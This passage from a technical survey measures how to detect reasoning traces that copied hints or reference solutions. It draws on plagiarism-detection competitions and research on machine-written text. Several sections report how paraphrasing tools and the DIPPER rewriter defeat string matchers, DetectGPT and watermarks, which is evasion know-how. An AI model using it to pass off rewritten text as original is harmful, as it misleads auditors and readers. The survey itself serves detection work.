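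Shrestha and Tessier's results also suggest that a high score alone is weak evidence that a student followed a particular teacher on a particular problem. They calculated the fraction of the change in a student's predictions that lay along directions given by the teacher. It ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, but it was about as high, 0.94 to 0.98, when they built the directions from other problems.

### Placing a trace among hint-free traces

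An average of hint-free scores is not enough to judge a single trace, because independent traces vary. The comparison needs their whole distribution for the problem in question:

1. Fix the check, the reference and the way of splitting both texts.
2. Have the same model write a few hundred traces from the problem alone, with the same sampling settings.
3. If the suspect trace is correct, keep only the correct ones, since a correct trace usually resembles a correct solution more than a wrong one does.
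4. Score every remaining trace against the reference.
5. Calculate p = (1 + number of control scores at or above the suspect's) / (1 + number of controls).
6. Flag the suspect if p is no higher than the false positive rate you can accept.

The value p estimates how often an independent trace would score at least this high. With 200 controls, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.5%. A false positive rate of 1% requires at least 99 controls.

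Suppose the reworded copy of the odd-number hint scores 0.84. Pairing is a well-known trick, so perhaps 34 of 200 hint-free control traces score at least that high too. Then p is 35/201, about 17%, which is above the 1% limit, so the copy isn't flagged. On a problem where only one of 200 controls reaches 0.84, p is 2/201, just under 1%, and a trace with the same score is flagged. The 1% limit puts the threshold just above the second-highest control score, which differs from problem to problem. One threshold for the whole dataset would flag too many traces on problems with a single natural method.

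Correct controls are difficult to collect on hard problems, where developers most want to use hints. On the problems that Qiu and Agarwal's smallest model had always failed, only 2.93% of new attempts without a solution were correct. At that rate, collecting 200 correct controls for one problem would take about 6,800 attempts. The largest model got none right in 140 attempts. A stronger model could write the controls, but its style would differ from the suspect's, and if that lowered the control scores, the threshold would be too low.

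Qiu and Agarwal's models also wrote 35% to 42% less when they had the solution. Controls written without it are therefore longer and have more chances to match by accident, which raises the threshold and causes real copies to be missed. Using a mismatched prompt for the controls may reduce this difference in length. Another option is to compare each trace only with controls of similar length.

### Several references for one problem

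Having more than one correct solution to a problem allows a test that needs neither a threshold nor hint-free traces. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a dataset that would suit this test, with ten correct solutions to every problem from AIME and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions). A frontier model wrote the solutions, and a second model removed the final answers to prevent any gain from copying those alone. Each hinted attempt uses one of the ten solutions.

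Suppose a developer picks the solution at random, then scores the finished trace against all ten. If the model ignored the solution in its prompt, that solution has no advantage over the other nine and will be the closest match one time in ten. Forced resemblance doesn't change this, because it is there whichever solution the developer picks. Among 1,000 traces, about 100 should then be closest to the solution shown. If the count is 280, and every trace that borrowed is closest to its source, the share c of traces that borrowed satisfies

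c + (1 − c)/10 = 0.28,

which gives c = 20%. The real share is higher if some of these traces ended up closer to a solution that the model never saw.

For this to work, correct solutions have to differ in ways that show up in the trace. Saadi and Wang (2026) provide some evidence that they do in *One Teacher, Many Views*. They kept the problem and the student's text fixed and swapped one valid reference solution for another. In the example they show, the teacher's five most likely next tokens before and after the swap had only one token in common. They point out that a reference solution contains its own order, phrasing, notation and intermediate quantities as well as the mathematics.

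The test works better for datasets than for single traces, because a trace that copied nothing still has a 10% chance of being closest to the solution in its prompt. In the example, 80 of the 280 traces closest to the solution in their prompt would have copied nothing. The test can also miss a lot of copying if all ten solutions came from one model and read alike.

### Shared errors and needless details

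A shared mistake, like a shared needless step, is unlikely to be a similarity that the problem forces on every solution. If the hint wrongly said "24 pairs" and the trace also said "24 pairs" before arriving at 2500, few people would think it was a coincidence. Shared unusual notation also suggests copying.

Research on exam copying puts numbers on this idea. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, studied tests that compare the multiple-choice answers of a suspected copier with those of a suspected source. For each question i, the test estimates π<sub>i</sub>, the probability that the suspect would have chosen the source's answer without copying. If M is the number of identical answers, the score is

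z = (M − sum of π<sub>i</sub>) / √(sum of π<sub>i</sub>(1 − π<sub>i</sub>)).

The numerator is the number of matches beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number. A high z suggests copying. In one version of the test, π<sub>i</sub> for a wrong answer depends on how many of the students who got the question wrong chose that option, so sharing a common mistake is weaker evidence of copying than sharing a rare one.

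Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. A copied answer is certain to match, while an independent answer matches with probability π<sub>i</sub>, so a match favours copying by a factor of 1/π<sub>i</sub>. For a right answer that 80% of similar students would give, the factor is 1.25. For a wrong answer that 5% would give, it is 20. If matches on different questions are independent, two such errors give a combined factor of 400, while ten such right answers give only about 9.

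That is a calculation, not an experimental result. Romero and colleagues counted all identical answers, right and wrong, so they did not test whether counting only shared errors works better. Several of their tests exceeded the intended false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. In data from Colombian school exams, the best test found less copying in rooms with stricter supervision, as a working test should, but supervision was not assigned at random. Romero and colleagues treat a high score as a reason to look more closely, never as proof, because students with a similar education tend to give similar answers even without copying.

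The hint-free controls can supply the probabilities for traces. Suppose the reference contains the needless check that 3 + 97 is also 100. If 1% of hint-free traces make that check and 30% of known copies do, finding it favours copying by a factor of 30. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measurement for programming. When the reference program was in the model's prompt, 13.0% of traces repeated a fragment of it word for word early on, compared with 1.3% when it was not, a factor of 10.

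Multiplying such factors is risky in mathematics because one step often leads to others. Suppose 30% of hint-free traces pair the odd numbers. All of those traces will also contain the sum of 100 and the 25 pairs. Treating the three features as independent gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, that they appear together, when the real figure is 30%. It is safer to count a method and everything that follows from it as a single feature.

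### The answer-first rate

A model that knows the answer may also state it earlier than a model that has to work it out. Lee and colleagues define a trace as answer-first if the correct final answer appears within the first 20% of the reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B 935 mathematics problems, once without the answer and once with the answer and a request for reasoning that reaches it, and kept only the correct traces.

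| Prompt | Answer in first 5% | Answer in first 20% | Median position of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 13.3% | 26.6% | 59% of the way through |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 41.9% | 47.4% | 30% of the way through |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | – | 36.0% | – |

Student models trained on answer-first traces scored 64.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 86.2% for those trained on the other traces written with access to the answer. Deleting the line that first stated the answer recovered most of the loss.

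The measure is a weak way to identify individual traces. More than a quarter of the traces from the problem-only prompt were also answer-first, probably because models guess, or because a small number comes up for some other reason. The rate also depends heavily on the problem. Lee and colleagues split the problems by whether the trace written with the answer was answer-first. Where it was, 48.9% of the traces written without the answer were answer-first too, compared with 6.0% for the remaining problems. A fair comparison therefore has to stay within one problem, as the hint-free procedure above does. It also has to stay within one model, because showing the answer barely changed the rate for one of the eight models tested.

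To find where the answer first appears in a trace, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a different method for AIME than for other tasks. AIME answers are integers, so it searches for the correct number standing by itself. This search can match too early if, for example, the answer is 25 and the trace includes a count of 25 pairs in an intermediate step. For other tasks, it uses a judge model, which may count only a complete statement of the answer and may not solve the problem or piece the answer together from separate steps.

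The answer-first rate detects reasoning that works backward from an answer, but a trace that borrows its steps from a solution can give them in the usual order, with the answer at the end. Even a perfect search would therefore miss the reworded copy of the odd-number hint, where 2500 is the second-to-last word.

### Making known copies

Hint-free traces show how often a check raises false alarms, but measuring its recall requires traces that are certain to contain a copy. Putting a solution in the prompt doesn't guarantee a copy, because the model may ignore it. Mahdavi and colleagues built a pipeline that solves this problem, though their goal was to produce better training data.

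In their pipeline, one model writes a trace while a second, the tutor, compares its progress with a reference solution. When the first model gets stuck, the tutor cuts the trace back to the last useful paragraph and writes a hint. The hint is then rewritten, using another prompt, in the style of the trace. This step may rephrase, reorder and split the hint, but may not add mathematics. The program inserts the rewritten hint into the trace, stores a copy, and lets the first model continue. The pipeline completed 2,130 traces, of which 1,362 contain at least one hint.

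This gives a developer a reworded passage whose source and position are known. The hints come in five strengths, from naming the next goal to carrying out a whole step, so the developer can report recall separately for each. A copied goal ("next, bound the sum") should be much harder to find than a copied derivation.

Two changes would make this material a fairer test. Every hint in the pipeline opens with a statement that the reasoning is not finished, usually followed by explicit questions. It would be better to remove this opening, because a check could learn to detect it without using the reference. The 768 traces without hints are also poor negatives because they come from problems the model could solve alone, so a check that only distinguished easy problems from hard ones would look good. Each spliced trace should have a hint-free partner for the same problem, where the model can produce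 one. Another limitation is that the tutor wrote the inserted passages, and a model that copies from its own prompt may reword differently.

Mahdavi and colleagues used their own detector to find hint-like passages that student models wrote to themselves after training on spliced traces. With one version of the training data, these passages appeared in about 30% of proof attempts. The detector found none in 1,440 attempts by a student trained only on traces without hints. If the attempts were independent, that would put the false positive rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But there were 32 attempts at each of 45 problems. If attempts at the same problem always turned out alike, there would be only 45 independent cases and the limit would be about 6%. The detector also looks for a style of writing, so this result does not apply to a check that compares content with a reference.

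### From error rates to verdicts

Suppose a developer measures 80% recall for a check on known copies, and 50 of 1,000 new traces (5%) are copies. At that recall, the check finds 40 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9.5 of the 950 independent traces on average, so precision is 40/49.5, or about 81%. With a false positive rate of 10%, it flags 95 independent traces and precision drops to about 30%, meaning that about 70% of the flagged traces are not copies.

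Precision also depends on how common copying is. The lower two rows of the table use the shares of close copying that Qiu and Agarwal found on OpenThoughts and MATH Level 5. These shares may be too high for a whole dataset because they cover only answers that the solution had corrected.

| Share of traces that are copies | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 10% false positive rate |
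|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 30% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 33% | 98% | 80% |

Flagging answer-first traces works far less well. If 5% of traces came from a prompt that showed the answer, and traces were answer-first at Lee and colleagues' rates, only about 9% of the flagged traces would have come from such a prompt.

A developer who only wants to know how much copying a dataset contains can manage with a less precise check, because the errors can be subtracted:

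share of copies = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate).

If 13.5% of traces are flagged, with a false positive rate of 10% and a recall of 80%, the estimated copying rate is (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%. If the true false positive rate is 12%, the estimate falls to about 2%. Because the estimate is this sensitive to the false positive rate when copying is rare, most of the effort should then go into the hint-free traces used to measure that rate.

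## Results from research on paraphrased plagiarism

The calculations above assumed 80% recall. Measuring recall requires a large set of passages known to be reworded copies, and plagiarism researchers have built several. The early sets contain essays and encyclopedia articles, and the recent ones contain scientific papers that language models rewrote.

### Early corpora and paraphrasing tools

The Short Answer corpus, from around 2011, contains five source texts and 95 answers of a few hundred words each. Writers copied 57 of the answers from a source, producing 19 near copies, 19 light revisions and 19 heavy revisions. The other 38 answer the same questions without copying, so they work like hint-free controls, which the larger corpora below lack.

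*Plagiarism Meets Paraphrasing* (Barrón-Cedeño, 2013) compared the kinds of rewording in plagiarized passages with the results of the 2010 PAN plagiarism detection competition. Plagiarism was harder to detect when the changes were more complex and when a passage contained more of them. Replacing words was the most common technique, and the reworded passages tended to be shorter than their sources.

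Online paraphrasing tools automated the replacement of words. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues ran Wikipedia articles, research papers and student theses through two of these tools, SpinBot and SpinnerChief. They then tried two kinds of check. The commercial services Turnitin and PlagScan search for matching strings in an index of known texts and report how much of a document matches. Longformer, a language model related to BERT, saw only the suspect paragraph and classified it as original or machine-paraphrased. It had trained on SpinBot's output. These are the results for Wikipedia text:

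| Version of the text | Turnitin match | PlagScan match | Longformer F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 65.0% | – |
| SpinnerChief, set to change every fourth word | 74.5% | 19.1% | 63.0% |
| SpinnerChief, set to change every second word | 50.1% | 3.1% | 67.1% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 0.5% | 99.9% |

SpinnerChief changed fewer words than its settings suggest, about 13% at the lower setting and 19% at the higher. The extra changes at the higher setting made text harder for both string matchers to detect but slightly improved the classifier's results, probably because each odd synonym is another sign of rewording. Human readers, who like the classifier saw only the suspect text, were right 78.4% of the time for SpinBot and 65.6% for SpinnerChief.

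Text paraphrased by language models contained fewer clues that it had been reworded. In *Are Neural Language Models Good Plagiarists?* (2021), Wahle, Ruas and colleagues had BERT, Longformer and a third model replace about 15% of the words in each paragraph with their own predictions. Each model, when used as a classifier, was best at recognizing its own paraphrases. Longformer had an average F1 of 85.8% on its own paraphrases and 67.0% on BERT's.

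In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2022), the group then studied models that rewrite whole sentences. Readers recognized paraphrases by GPT-3 with 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing, compared with 82% for SpinnerChief. PlagScan also performed at chance level, with an F1 of 49% to 50%, while the best detector, GPT-3, reached 64% to 67%. Wahle and colleagues had deliberately made the test hard by selecting paraphrases that kept the meaning but shared few words with the original.

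Classifiers that read only the suspect text are of little use for finding copied hints. They look for signs that a machine rewrote something, but a machine writes every reasoning trace, whether or not the trace contains copied material. The PAN competitions are more relevant because their systems compare the suspect text with a source.

### PAN 2025

PAN's main plagiarism competitions ended in 2015. The organizers revived them ten years later with text that language models had reworded, as Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*. They built the test from scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv:

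1. Take a source paper and use embeddings to find the paper most similar to it.
2. Select paragraphs in the second paper and match each one with a similar paragraph in the source.
3. Have a language model paraphrase the source paragraph, and put the result in place of the second paper's paragraph.

The final set has 78,038 pairs of papers, of which 54,173 contain plagiarism. Another 18,939 contain "altered" paragraphs, which a model rewrote without using the source paper, and 4,926 are unchanged. The altered paragraphs are meant to expose systems that flag machine-written text regardless of where its content came from.

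The organizers used three types of prompt with three models: Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). In the simple prompt, used for 60% of the paragraphs, they asked for a paraphrase for a professional audience. They noticed that this changed technical text too little, especially text with formulas, so in the default prompt (30%) they asked for new sentence structures and added "The less token overlap, the better." In the complex prompt (10%), they asked for a complete rephrasing and included the preceding paragraph so that the new text would fit its surroundings.

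Competing systems had to mark the copied passages in both papers. Recall here is the share of copied characters that a system marks, and precision is the share of marked characters that are copied. These are "micro" scores, in which long passages count for more than short ones. The main score also penalizes a system that reports one passage in several pieces:

plagdet = F1 / log<sub>2</sub>(1 + granularity),

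where granularity is the average number of detections for each passage found. With one detection per passage the divisor is 1, so an F1 of 0.6 gives a plagdet of 0.6. With two detections per passage, the same F1 gives 0.38.

The organizers ran several baselines. The oldest looks for shared character n-grams, and *Team jr at Generative Plagiarism Detection 2025* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a search for runs of 50 characters that occur in both papers after spaces and punctuation are removed. The embedding baselines find the closest source paragraph for each suspect paragraph and flag the pair if its cosine similarity passes a threshold chosen on the training data. The table's last column gives the plagdet of the same systems on older competition data.

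| System | Recall | Precision | Granularity | plagdet | plagdet, older data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character n-grams (baseline) | 0.08 | 0.59 | 2.20 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Llama embeddings (baseline) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2 embeddings (baseline) | 0.57 | 0.32 | 1.06 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Linq embeddings (baseline) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors (team yukino) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.49 | – |
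| Seeds and blocks (Su and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| E5 sentence embeddings (Foshan University) | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Word filters, then BERT (Luo and colleagues) | 0.12 | 0.53 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The n-gram baseline missed 92% of the copied text, the same kind of failure as in the reworded odd-number hint example. Its precision of 0.59 is more surprising, because the method reports only long exact matches. Some of the false matches may come from wording that papers on closely related topics already share.

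Linq is an encoder trained for text search. The poor results of Qwen2 and Llama, which are general language models, fit the earlier finding that a language model's vectors need further training before they are useful for comparing texts. Linq was not an official entry, because the organizers added it after the teams had submitted. The best official entry, one of the simplest, averaged GloVe's fixed word vectors over each sentence. It beat a modern sentence encoder, though the teams also differed in how they merged their matches.

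Luo and colleagues show how filtering out sentence pairs too early can ruin a detection system. They used two filters to remove pairs that shared too few words or three-character sequences, then ran a BERT classifier on the rest. The filters saved a lot of computation, but they also discarded many of the thoroughly reworded copies the classifier was meant to find.

### False accusations between related papers

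A good system should flag altered paragraphs far less often than plagiarized ones. Both the Llama and Qwen2 baselines flagged them more often, Llama about twice as often, which is the most worrying result for anyone who wants to use embeddings as evidence. The competing teams' systems did better, flagging altered paragraphs less often than plagiarized ones.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute these results to how they chose the papers. The papers in each pair cover similar topics, so most paragraphs in one resemble something in the other, and the two encoders could not distinguish this resemblance from copying. That explains the many false alarms. It doesn't fully explain why real copies scored lower than altered paragraphs, since a paraphrase should be at least as close to its source as a paragraph from another paper is.

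Even Linq's precision of 0.58 means that 42% of the text it flagged was not plagiarized. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem usually have more in common than two papers on the same topic, so a similar check on reasoning traces could easily have lower precision.

### Older data and harder prompts

The organizers also ran the systems on data from an earlier competition. The abstract of their overview gives its year as 2015, but the results table and the discussion both give 2012, which is almost certainly right. Every embedding system they could run did much worse on this data, while the n-gram baseline's plagdet rose from 0.08 to 0.29, the best of all the systems.

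Some of this fall comes from the scoring. The 2025 plagiarism consists of whole paragraphs, but earlier competitions also inserted single sentences and parts of sentences. On the 2012 data, Linq, which compares paragraphs, averaged about eight detections per passage. Its recall of 0.45 and precision of 0.71 give an F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.68 on the new data. The granularity penalty then reduces the 2012 score from 0.55 to 0.17.

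The fall was more serious for two of the teams, with recall dropping from 0.38 to 0.01 for Su and colleagues and from 0.57 to 0.03 for Foshan University. Both had chosen their thresholds on the 2025 training data. A developer who ran a plagiarism detector on reasoning traces with its published settings might get a similar drop in recall, and would need a set of known copies to detect it.

The wording of the paraphrasing prompt also affected detection. Almost every system found the largest share of copies among those made with the simple prompt, and all found the smallest share among those made with the complex one. In Luo and colleagues' own validation runs, recall was 0.39 for simple rewording, 0.26 for medium and 0.21 for hard. Precision fell from 0.57 to 0.05, but this exaggerates the prompt's effect, because the hardest prompt produced only about a tenth of the copied paragraphs and precision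 falls when copies are rare. Mistral's paraphrases were the easiest to detect, perhaps because Mistral, the smallest of the three models, was also the worst at following instructions.

The organizers' two assessments of the competition seem to conflict. The competition overview calls the scores disappointing compared with 2014, when most entries had a plagdet above 0.8. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) says that simple embedding similarity found the replaced paragraphs relatively easily. Linq's results fit both assessments, since it had high recall but raised many false alarms. Bevendorff and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to insert paragraphs into a finished paper, so for 2026 the organizers had models write whole papers from several sources.

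### PAN 2026

In the 2026 competition, systems received a generated paper and had to find its sources among 100,000 scientific papers. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers made the generated papers. A language model merged the abstracts of two sources, shortened the result to about a third of its length, and wrote a full paper from the new abstract and the source texts. If there were third and fourth sources, the model merged them into the generated paper one at a time in the same way. The final test has 200 papers by four models. Of these, 32 have two sources, 122 have three and 46 have four.

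The organizers chose the 200 from 898 usable drafts, partly by asking other language models which drafts still contained recoverable traces of their sources, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on unselected drafts.

The main measure, nDCG@10, rewards a system for putting the true sources near the top of its first ten results. Each result has a relevance rel, which is 0 if the paper is not a source. With three sources, the last one merged has a relevance of 2 and the others 1, since it has the most influence on the final text. With four, the values are 3, 2, 1 and 1. The score is

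DCG@10 = sum over ranks i from 1 to 10 of (2<sup>rel<sub>i</sub></sup> − 1) / log<sub>2</sub>(i + 1),

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (DCG@10 of the best possible ranking).

For three sources, the best possible ranking scores 3/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.13. A system that ranks the most relevant source second and another source fifth, but misses the remaining source, gets 3/1.585 + 1/2.585 = 2.28. Its nDCG@10 is 2.28/4.13, or 0.55. A system that finds only the most relevant source but ranks it first gets 3/4.13, or 0.73, so a high score doesn't mean the system found every source.

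| Method | nDCG@10 | Share of sources in top 10 | Share in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers (baseline) | 0.184 | 17.0% | 22.0% |
| Linq embeddings (baseline) | 0.391 | 44.5% | 72.6% |
| BM25 on the whole paper (baseline) | 0.553 | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| BM25 on each paragraph | 0.626 | 63.0% | – |
| E5 embeddings | 0.385 | 43.3% | 67.6% |
| E5 embeddings and BM25 | 0.585 | 61.2% | 82.0% |
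| BGE-M3 embeddings and BM25 | 0.613 | 64.8% | 83.2% |
| The same, cross-encoder score replaces the others | 0.491 | 56.5% | 82.3% |
| The same, cross-encoder score blended in | 0.642 | 67.1% | 84.0% |
| BM25 and embeddings on each sentence (team JLP) | 0.799 | 85.4% | 96.3% |

#### Why shared words still worked

BM25 beat the embedding baseline by a wide margin, even though it compares words and paraphrasing replaces many of them. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this to the vocabulary of physics and computer science, the fields of most of the source papers. A model can change "we use" to "we employ", but "Hamiltonian" has no synonym, and a looser term would change the meaning. Technical terms and short technical phrases therefore tend to survive paraphrasing, and a long paper contains many of them.

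BM25 also gives these terms the most weight. Its weight for a word is roughly the natural logarithm of N/n, where N is the number of papers in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 100,000 papers, a word found in half of them has a weight of about 0.7, and a word found in ten has a weight of about 9.2. A few rare terms that the paraphrase leaves unchanged can therefore outweigh hundreds of common words that it changes. An embedding of the same text mostly reflects its subject, which many other papers share.

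Numbers survive paraphrasing too, since models usually preserve them as facts. But matching them worked poorly, because common values such as 0.5 or 100 occur in thousands of papers and a model that merges several papers has to leave out many of their results.

#### Why short queries won

The winning team, JLP, used each sentence of the suspect paper as a separate query. It searched whole papers with BM25 and paragraphs with an embedding model, combined the two rankings for each sentence, and added up the results over all sentences. The team tested different query lengths on 200 practice papers of its own. Single-sentence queries worked better than all longer queries of up to ten sentences, and better than using the whole paper as one query.

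A generated paper with three sources mixes their ideas, so when the whole paper is used as one query, it may match a general paper on the shared topic better than it matches any one source. Most sentences probably draw on only one source, so searching with a sentence that contains a rare term can find that source. Entries from another team, FosuAI, support this explanation. The team used BM25 alone but searched with each paragraph separately, and scored 0.626, compared with 0.553 for BM25 on the whole paper. JLP's practice papers also let it tune the rest of its system, so query length can't account for all of its lead.

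#### Replacing scores and blending them

Team ENGsTF added a cross-encoder as a second stage. Replacing the original score with the cross-encoder's lowered nDCG@10 from 0.613 to 0.491, while blending the two scores raised it to 0.642.

The likely cause is that the team scored the suspect paper in chunks, because the cross-encoder couldn't read a full paper, and kept each candidate's highest score for any chunk. A candidate could then rank high because it had one passage on the same topic, even if it shared no rare terms with the rest of the paper. Blending the cross-encoder's score with BM25's kept the evidence about those terms, which was lost when the team replaced BM25's score entirely.

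#### A second test set

The organizers also ran some of the systems on 543 papers that one model had written from three sources in a single prompt, with no selection for recoverable traces. BM25 scored 0.477, Linq 0.450, and matching numbers only 0.065. BM25's lead over embeddings almost disappeared, which suggests that the large gap in the main test depends partly on how the organizers made and selected the papers.

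Other findings were consistent with the earlier results. E5 embeddings alone scored 0.443, and adding BM25 raised this to 0.690. BM25 on separate paragraphs scored 0.699, again well above BM25 on the whole paper. Replacing the scores with the cross-encoder's again lowered nDCG@10, this time from 0.597 to 0.447. JLP had not submitted code, so there is no result for single-sentence queries.

Some generated papers may not be copies. In the main test, no system found either source for one paper about digital health and mental well-being. Its listed sources were about turning stories into videos and about a type of image-recognition model. The organizers concluded that the model had made the paper up. An auditor who counts every trace written with a solution in the prompt as a copy would likewise mislabel any trace that doesn't use the solution.

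### Experts who looked for borrowed methods

The organizers of the PAN tests know the sources because they put them there. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) studied research proposals and papers that AI systems had presented as original. They asked 13 experts to assume that the 50 documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals on topics the experts knew well, and 14 were examples that earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do.

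The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant that every part of the proposed method corresponded to a part of a method in one or two earlier papers. A score of 4 meant that the document took a large part of its method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted both scores as plagiarism and asked the source papers' authors to confirm the cases. Those authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The share was 36% if it included cases where the authors could not be reached.

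The experts in the study also sometimes went too far. Source authors responded about 18 documents that the experts had scored 4 or 5, and six of these then dropped to 3 or lower. So a third of the accusations that source authors checked did not hold up, even though these authors had some interest in seeing their own work recognized. The experts were told to look for plagiarism, which probably made them see more of it.

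In one confirmed case, a proposal for measuring a language model's uncertainty followed a published paper component by component but renamed the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph". BM25 works on paraphrased text because technical terms like the original one usually survive rewording. The earlier project's reviewers, who were judging novelty and feasibility, had not noticed the source.

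To test automated tools, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals. They then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet different amounts of help in detecting the copying.

| Information available to the detector | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
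| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

In a smaller test of 36 proposals, neither Turnitin nor OpenScholar, a search system with passages from 45 million papers, found any of the copies. The gap between the first two rows of the table shows that finding the source was harder than recognizing it. If the models recognized copies equally well in both settings, the search brought up the source for about 58% of the proposals with Claude and 77% with GPT-4o.

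These percentages measure only recall, although Gupta and Pruthi call them accuracy, because all 480 proposals were copies. A detector that answered "plagiarized" every time would have scored 100%. The test doesn't measure how often either model would flag an independent proposal on the same topic as plagiarized. Today's models are also much stronger than these two.

### What carries over to reasoning traces

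Someone who audits traces for copied hints usually has the hint already, so they can skip the hardest part of detecting plagiarism, which is finding the source. The relevant row in Gupta and Pruthi's test is therefore the first, where models that saw both texts recognized about 89% of the disguised copies. PAN 2025 is also a fair comparison because its systems received both papers. The PAN 2026 results matter mainly when the auditor doesn't know which solution a trace may have used, for instance after a developer has mixed traces from several pipelines.

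However, the auditor loses the advantage of rare terms. A rare term can single out one paper among 100,000 because the others don't contain it, but a trace and a reference solution address the same problem, so they share its vocabulary. If the problem asks about the eigenvalues of a matrix, the word "eigenvalue" will appear in nearly every trace, copied or not. BM25 with weights from a general collection would count that word as strong evidence of copying.

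Computing the weights from hint-free traces for the same problem would correct this. With 200 such traces, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of ln(200/200), or zero. If 60 contain the word "pair", its weight is 1.2, and a term in only two of them has a weight of 4.6. An unusual name or auxiliary quantity from the reference solution would then get a high weight, as a rare technical term does in a search for papers.

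Word matching is less useful for short hints. The generated papers are long enough to keep many telltale terms, but the odd-number hint has only 24 words, and its reworded copy keeps none that would identify it. Word matching should work better on a full reference solution of several hundred words, especially one with its own notation.

The success of single-sentence queries supports comparing traces in small pieces, but JLP added up evidence from a whole paper before ranking its sources. An auditor checking whether a model borrowed one particular step has only a sentence or two, and one sentence can match by accident. The blending result is easier to apply. An auditor who adds a cross-encoder or a language model to an existing check should keep the word-matching score and test the combination on known copies before replacing that score with the new one.

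The false accusations in PAN 2025 are probably the best warning for an audit of traces, because they arose between papers that shared only a topic. An audit also needs to be tested on harder negatives, which are independent answers to the same question. None of the large tests in this section includes them, and the small Short Answer corpus has only 38, all written by people.

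## Results from research on detecting machine-written text

Research on detecting machine-written text includes a large test with independent answers to the same questions. Most detectors in this field examine only the suspect text, but a few compare it with stored originals, which is much closer to searching a reasoning trace for a copied hint.

### Detectors with and without an original

DetectGPT examines only the suspect text. It makes small changes to the text and uses a language model to calculate how probable each version is. Machine-written text tends to be much more probable than its altered versions. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Like the classifiers in the plagiarism research, neither kind of detector can find a copied hint.

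Watermarking and retrieval both require preparation before the text is generated. In watermarking, a program uses the previous token and a secret rule to put part of the vocabulary on a "green" list before the model picks each token, then makes the green tokens more likely. The detector counts the green tokens in the text. In retrieval, the company that runs the model stores everything the model writes, and the detector searches the store for the closest match to the suspect text.

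The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) groups watermarks and retrieval together as "prepared" detectors and calls the rest "post-hoc". For detecting copying, it matters more whether the detector has a possible source to compare the text with, and only retrieval does. A developer who keeps each hint with its trace already has everything needed for this comparison.

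### Rewording with DIPPER

To test detectors, Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model trained on the paired novel translations in PAR3. It has two settings, each from 0 to 100. The first controls how much the wording changes, and a value of 20 changes roughly 20% of the words. The second controls how much the order changes and is based on Kendall's tau. Krishna and colleagues used wording values up to 60, so even their most heavily reworded texts probably kept about 40% of the original words.

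The researchers had three language models write 300-token texts and paraphrased each text once. For every detector, they chose the threshold that flagged 1% of human-written texts on the same prompts. They preferred a fixed, low false positive rate to AUROC because AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that would flag far too many human-written texts.

The table shows results for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, continuing Wikipedia articles. The last column is the share of paraphrases whose SP similarity to the original was above 0.76, the average for human paraphrases.

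| Wording setting | Order setting | DetectGPT | Watermark | Meaning kept, by SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrasing | – | 70.3% | 100% | – |
| 20 | 0 | 28.7% | 97.1% | 99.2% |
| 40 | 0 | 15.4% | 85.8% | 98.4% |
| 60 | 0 | 8.7% | 68.9% | 96.9% |
| 60 | 60 | 4.6% | 57.2% | 94.3% |

Changing about a fifth of the words eliminated more than half of DetectGPT's detections. The watermark was harder to remove, probably because the words DIPPER left unchanged were still mostly from the watermark's green list.

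Even without paraphrasing, DetectGPT did worse on text from larger models. At the same false positive rate, it detected 14.3% of the texts by OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, and none of those by GPT-3.5.

### Searching stored answers

Krishna and colleagues then tested retrieval on answers to open questions that call for a long explanation. Their first database held 3,000 answers by the model under test. One version scores a suspect text by its best embedding match among the stored answers. The other uses BM25 to find the best match, then scores the pair by the words they share, regardless of order:

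score = 2 × shared words / (words in the suspect text + words in the match).

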